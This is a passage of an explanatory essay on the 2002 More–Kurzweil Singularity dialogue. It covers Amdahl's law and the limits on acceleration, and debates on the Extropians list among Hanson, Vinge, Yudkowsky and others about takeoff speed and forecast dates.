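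A simple calculation, which is not in the dialogue, illustrates what happens when there is no way around the slow part. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on work that computers can speed up and 10 on work that they can't, such as waiting for an experiment or a decision. If computers do their part a thousand times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours. The project still takes slightly more than 10 days, so the whole is 9.9 times faster, not 1,000 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

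Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With p = 0.9, the result cannot exceed 10, however large s becomes. But if computers also take over most of the remaining work, so that p = 0.99, the limit rises to 100.

The same reasoning applies to Kurzweil's own figures for hardware and software. After twelve years at his rates, a job that initially spent half its time waiting for processors and half waiting for programmers is only eight times faster, because almost all the remaining time is programming. From then on, its speed doubles about every six years, the same rate as programming. More's conclusion follows if the slow input is indispensable in this way. Kurzweil's follows if a fast input can replace a slow one. If more computing can make up for less programming, so that the result depends on the two multiplied together, their growth rates add and the result doubles about every ten months.

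### Coding and AI research

Amdahl's law also applies to programmers who use AI. Suppose AI lets a company's programmers write code three times as fast, but the company releases only one and a half times as much software. Coding must then have made up half of the work, and even instantaneous coding would only double the releases. The other half might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. More's point about adoption would add a further delay, because customers would still have to start using the new software.

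AI research is a more important case, because Kurzweil's argument depends on each generation of technology helping to build the next. People disagree about whether this research can run ahead of the rest of the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the argument that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If so, slow adoption would delay invention as well as its effects, and More's case would be stronger than he made it in 2002. The essay also gives the main reply, that developers can improve some skills, such as coding, inside the laboratory. An AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills that helped it learn other things with little feedback from the world.

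*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is much closer to Kurzweil's view. It argues that AI capable of accelerating research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. More thought slow institutions would delay the Singularity. In the paper's scenario, they are a serious problem mainly because research would outrun them, which might leave people badly prepared for the Singularity instead of delaying it.

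### How much delay?

More admitted that he had no way of modelling his braking factors, and said this was why he wouldn't give specific forecasts. He thought they might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps by 20, which would move Kurzweil's date of 2045 to between about 2047 and 2065. This is a large concession, because a two-year delay would be too small to matter much to their disagreement.

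More also thought that human psychology would eventually stop slowing progress, once people understood thoughts, emotions and social processes well enough to adjust them. He expected this to happen only shortly before the Singularity, so Kurzweil's equations might overstate progress in the early stages and understate it in the last ones, "as practice catches up to technology".

This makes More's surge less gradual than it first appears. If technology keeps improving while its effects lag, a large backlog builds up, and many of the effects then arrive within a short period. More's curve would start below Kurzweil's and finish more steeply. This view also fits poorly with what he wrote in 1998, when he expected even a superintelligence to work mostly at the pace of ordinary organisations. In 2002 he still expected constraints to slow the approach to the Singularity, but he largely dropped them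 for the final stretch, where a sharp break would have to happen.

### More's view in 2025

More returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* on 22 June 2025 and *The Non-Singular Singularity* on 24 August. In the opening of the first essay, reproduced on Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* page, he repeats his old position that economics and other non-technical factors will slow the practical effects of AI. In the second, he separates different meanings of "singularity", as he had done for Kurzweil, and asks whether an intelligence explosion would follow human-level AI and whether people could keep accelerating change without such an explosion.

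His view of what could slow the surge has therefore changed little in 27 years, but he seems less sure that there is a general acceleration to slow. A reader of the second essay pointed out that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by 79% between 1985 and 2020. Someone, apparently More, replied that recent history does offer little evidence for a Singularity that arrives through steady exponential growth. He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead, and that AI might yet speed up economic growth, though there had been no sign of this so far. In 2002 More had found Kurzweil's trends compelling and doubted only how soon their effects would arrive.

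The reader's other figures complicate More's favourite example. US productivity grew by 39% between 1990 and 2005, a period that includes the gains he credited to companies finally reorganising around computers, but by only 21% between 2005 and 2020, although computers kept getting much better. If More was right about the cause, companies did catch up with the technology, but doing so gave them a temporary boost rather than a lasting acceleration.

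## How the Extropians list and other readers argued the question

Subscribers to the Extropians list argued about the Singularity throughout the spring of 2002, but apparently none of them replied to the dialogue. One mentioned it in passing while complaining about something else. Subscribers had debated the same questions for years, however, and some held a position that neither More nor Kurzweil defended. The direct replies came from Gottfried Mayer, Thomas Kristan and Mike Treder on KurzweilAI.net's forum.

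### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and that September he opened the discussion to the whole list for two weeks. He and More both disputed Vinge's view of how fast change would come. Vinge replied that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speedup might look vertical next to human history.

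Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney, in *Singularity* (1998), answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power to matter. In a few decades they would supply most of it, and later thousands or millions of times as much as humanity, so the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson thought this was plausible, but he pointed out that it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, compared with 6.3 years for the industrial economy in his own model. Growth three times as fast would be extraordinary, but much closer to what More later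 called a surge than to Vinge's transformation within days.

Finney also worried about "social shear", in which laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead and others hanging back. He noted that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that people had always had many more ideas than they could carry out, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had always limited growth. More made nearly the same argument to Kurzweil in 2002. Hanson's version suggests that it is better to forecast by extrapolating economic output, because past output, unlike past computing power, already reflects the delay in absorbing new ideas.

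The most explicit argument for a sharp break came from Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while humans design them, and that computers as able as humans then take over the design work. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed would therefore become infinite after four years, another finite-time singularity. Hanson objected that research doesn't scale this way. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and nobody would expect twice as many computer researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback. He considered it pessimistic because it left out, for example, improvements in the quality of thought.

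Hanson's objection is strong against the arithmetic but weaker against the general idea. His evidence was about adding researchers, who get in each other's way and duplicate work, whereas Yudkowsky imagined making each researcher faster. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, argued more simply that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback loop was nothing new. He expected it to continue but saw no reason why growth should become explosive instead of merely exponential.

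Vinge reduced his concept to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. He treated speed as a separate matter, distinguishing a "hard takeoff" from a "soft" one. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from a finely distributed computer system. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Enhanced humans tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of humanity and its technology into one superorganism, named after a book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock. Vinge therefore considered the software problem More had raised a bigger threat to the Singularity than More did, but he still thought a sharp break was most likely.

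Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, then gave up and concluded that Vinge's term seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He considered Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed separate from the concept, and complained that Vinge wouldn't elaborate on or defend them.

### Horizons and slow singularities

Michael Lorrey argued in the same discussion that nobody would ever reach the Singularity. As people became more intelligent, they would see further ahead, so the Singularity would always lie in the future, and they would always think of themselves as human. This is More's idea of a moving horizon, and it also resembles Kurzweil's claim that the changes would make sense to someone at every stage.

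Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might see it that way, but he still preferred "singularity". The change might be as large as going from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He compared it with the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The child includes the embryo, but it would be strange to say that the embryo had just seen a bit further ahead. This is also a good reply to Kurzweil, because the person who understands the change may have little in common with the one who began it.

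Lorrey returned to the subject in September 2000, when another subscriber asked how a singularity could be slow. He explained that in a fast one, a smarter-than-human AI or an uploaded mind appears and undergoes runaway growth within days, weeks or months. In a slow one, people first spend a long period adding capabilities to their minds, until the biological part is so small that they might not notice its death. Lorrey bet on the slow version, so More's surge had a supporter on the list 17 months before the dialogue.

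More also called the surge a "phase transition", and Mayer's reply on the KurzweilAI.net forum dealt with phase transitions and with limits set by heat. The comparison only partly suits More's case, because water that cools steadily stays liquid until it reaches its freezing point, which shows that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect. Heat limits support his case, since a computer that can't get rid of its heat has to run more slowly, however clever its designers are.

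### Yudkowsky's third position

Yudkowsky thought that both men's dates were far too late. In October 2001 another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, joked that forecasting 2040 or 2050 was safe because the forecaster would by then be in a home for the elderly, or frozen. Yudkowsky replied that he saw a 90 percent chance of the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020. He would extend this range to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He considered 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for unless a nuclear war or a revolt against machines intervened. Five weeks before the dialogue, he said that 2008 to 2015 was the more likely part of his range.

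Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that the Singularity was about accelerating change. On 20 March 2002 a subscriber called John B described the Singularity as people falling further behind technology until they could no longer adapt. Yudkowsky answered that it is, by definition, the point at which technology improves on human intelligence, after which present models of the future break down. He called the acceleration version a "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

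Yudkowsky was answering John B, but his definition also challenges both More and Kurzweil. Kurzweil extended trends that human minds had produced into a period when better minds would do the work. If Yudkowsky was right, those trends would stop being a guide just when they became most interesting. The slowdown More expected from companies, customers and habits depends on how humans behave, and that may be little help in predicting a world where smarter minds make the important decisions. More could reply that he, too, considered superintelligence a "central aspect and driver" of the Singularity. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how long humans would control the pace.

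Yudkowsky had good reason to say he was using "Singularity" as Vinge meant it, since Vinge had reduced his concept to two claims and mentioned speed in neither. His argument that the other version came later was weaker. In the dialogue, More traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who apparently used it in something like that other sense in the 1950s, without implying superhuman intelligence.

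All his dates for the Singularity, even 2025, have passed without it, while the mid-century forecasts he dismissed could still prove right. This suggests that he badly underestimated how hard the Singularity would be to reach, though it doesn't refute his definition or his view that change would be abrupt once it came.

### Bets and markets

Finney (2002) quotes a subscriber named Harvey, probably Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant on the Extropy Institute's board. Harvey offered to bet anyone $10,000 that the Singularity would not occur by 1 January 2010, provided that people could agree on what it was. He suggested that these bets could be his retirement plan.

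Finney responded with a forecast for something easier to define, the winning of the Feynman Grand Prize. The prize would go to whoever built both a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and a calculating device that fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. Finney suspected that this would take nearly Singularity-level technology. In 1996 he had set up a question about the prize on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market. Traders at first expected someone to win in the late 2020s or around 2030, but by March 2002 their estimate was 2018.

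Chris Hibbert then supplied prices from a market that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had run from 1999 to 2001. On a scale where 100 means certainty, Hibbert reported these bids and asking prices:

| Someone wins the prize by | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | 30 |
| 2015 | 40 | 50 |
| 2020 | 65 | 75 |

Even these enthusiasts thought the prize would probably go unclaimed in 2010, so Finney's evidence mostly supported Harvey, who would have won his bet. The traders were also too optimistic, since nobody had won the prize by 2020. On the KurzweilAI.net forum, Kristan expected a sudden jump around 2020, the earliest year More thought possible, but no such jump happened.

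Colin Hales made fun of the exercise. In *I've decided when the Singularity will occur* (2002), he chose 4 p.m. on 21 December 2012, the end of the Mayan calendar, because it fell on a Friday and everyone could leave work early for the party. He claimed the merchandising rights and said the date would suit anyone with a Singularity book to sell.

### Who got the credit

Hales's joke was partly aimed at Kurzweil, who Hales thought had taken over the Singularity. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had a similar complaint. In an essay on Edge, Kurzweil had written of a new era, "I call it 'the Singularity'". Broderick parodied this by saying that he too had recently driven a self-powered vehicle, which he called "a bicycle". He objected that the essay didn't acknowledge Vinge, whose term had been in use for 15 years.

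The list's one known mention of the dialogue came out of this quarrel. Hales had suggested that More was involved in "back room spin-doctoring", and More demanded an explanation, saying that he had nothing to do with the Edge essay. On 31 March Hales explained that "the very public dialogue between the two of you" had made him wonder about a joint publicity strategy. He had dropped the idea almost at once, and he apologised. He did not discuss the dialogue's arguments. More had credited Vinge in the dialogue with popularising the term.

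### Would AI pull ahead of people?

In April 2002 Kurzweil debated Gregory Stock at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* (Angelica, 2002), an announcement from KurzweilAI.net, gives the debate's title as "BioFuture or MachineFuture?" Finney hadn't attended, but he assumed Kurzweil had the better case, since machines improve much faster than biology.

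In an account that Samantha Atkins quotes in her reply, Yudkowsky described the debate differently. He said Kurzweil argued that humans and machines would be integrated throughout and that AI would never pull ahead, while Stock argued that pure AIs would have a tremendous advantage. Stock also thought uploading and brain-computer links were too difficult to be feasible, so machines would quickly outpace humans, who would remain biological. Yudkowsky found Stock much more sensible.

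Two months earlier, Kurzweil had told More that nonbiological intelligence would dwarf unenhanced humans. His reported position seems to contradict that, unless AI pulls ahead only of people who refuse enhancement. But if the links between brains and computers arrive late or work badly, the merger that Kurzweil and More both expected won't happen in time, and the result will look like the AI-Singularity.

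Atkins thought the debaters hadn't made clear what they meant by "important", since AIs might make most of the discoveries while medical technology and enhancement mattered more to the people left behind. A subscriber who signed as "Reason" asked whether an uploaded person who could improve himself would wait for the laggards. He thought some would go ahead and some would stay behind as guides, because it takes only one person to choose each role. Max More had also expected people to be at different stages of the transition, but he didn't discuss what the leaders would owe everyone else.

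### Salvation and inevitability

More ended his forecast by warning that the Singularity could become a substitute for religious salvation, especially if people thought others would bring it about on a particular date. Most people hold religious beliefs, he said, and many are attracted to the idea of sudden salvation, such as the Christian "rapture", in which God takes the saved to a better place. He called those who waited for the Singularity like this "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He thought even Vinge's phrase about throwing away all the old rules in "the blinking of an eye" came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

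In January 2002 Yudkowsky objected to an essay on transhumanist politics in which J. Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted a "millennial apocalyptic" belief and dismissed the dangers of technology. Yudkowsky replied that the list's own debates about those dangers showed otherwise. More accepted part of the criticism, but applied it to how some people used the idea, not to the idea itself.

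Kurzweil suggested that the human wish for salvation might not be irrational, and that perhaps people have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". Religions might then have hijacked the Singularity, rather than the other way around. He gave no reason to believe this. Evolution can't give people a desire because of something that will happen thousands of years later, and a widespread wish for rescue is no evidence that rescue is coming. Treder also discussed salvation in his reply on the forum.

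Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity. He thought technology could go wrong, with "profoundly disturbing consequences", so people had to pay attention to ethics. But he also said that halting progress was "essentially impossible". More didn't consider the Singularity inevitable and thought it would take "vast amounts of hard work" as well as wisdom and luck. In his rejoinder, he moved closer to Kurzweil by conceding that a cultural revolt probably wouldn't stop progress everywhere.

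Yudkowsky made the harshest criticism of Kurzweil's view on SL4, a separate email list. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested there that Kurzweil was trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, saying that Kurzweil only wanted to convince people that it would happen. He said Kurzweil would see it as a hole in his argument if someone's actions could make the Singularity come sooner or turn out better, because without them it might come later or turn out worse.

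Two of Kurzweil's remarks had particularly puzzled Yudkowsky. One came from an online conversation that June, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but didn't expect change to start outpacing people's understanding before 2040. The other came at the Foresight gathering, where Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil said this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's "Singularity" was just the ordinary progress of technology, which would produce superhuman minds without being changed by them.

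Kurzweil's fitted curve supports this complaint. It shows $1,000 buying the computing power of one brain in late 2023 and of a thousand brains in 2032, with no break when machines overtake people. Kurzweil could have defended this with Hanson's 1998 point that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may need ever more thinking just to stay on trend. But he would have had to explain why minds a million times faster would provide just enough extra thinking to keep the curve smooth.

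Yudkowsky's other criticisms were less fair. He said Kurzweil would never admit there might be a quicker way to AI than copying the brain, but Kurzweil had told More that copying the brain was only one possible way. Kurzweil had also told More that there would be a gap between human-level AI and the Singularity because other technologies would need time to mature. This is a mild version of More's own argument about delay, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to More too.

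Yudkowsky had forecast that the Singularity would come only five years later if nobody organised a drive for it, so by his own estimate action would have little effect on the date. The better reason to act is that people might affect how it turns out. Kurzweil had accepted this when he told More that technology could go badly wrong, and people can work to prevent that even if the date is fixed.
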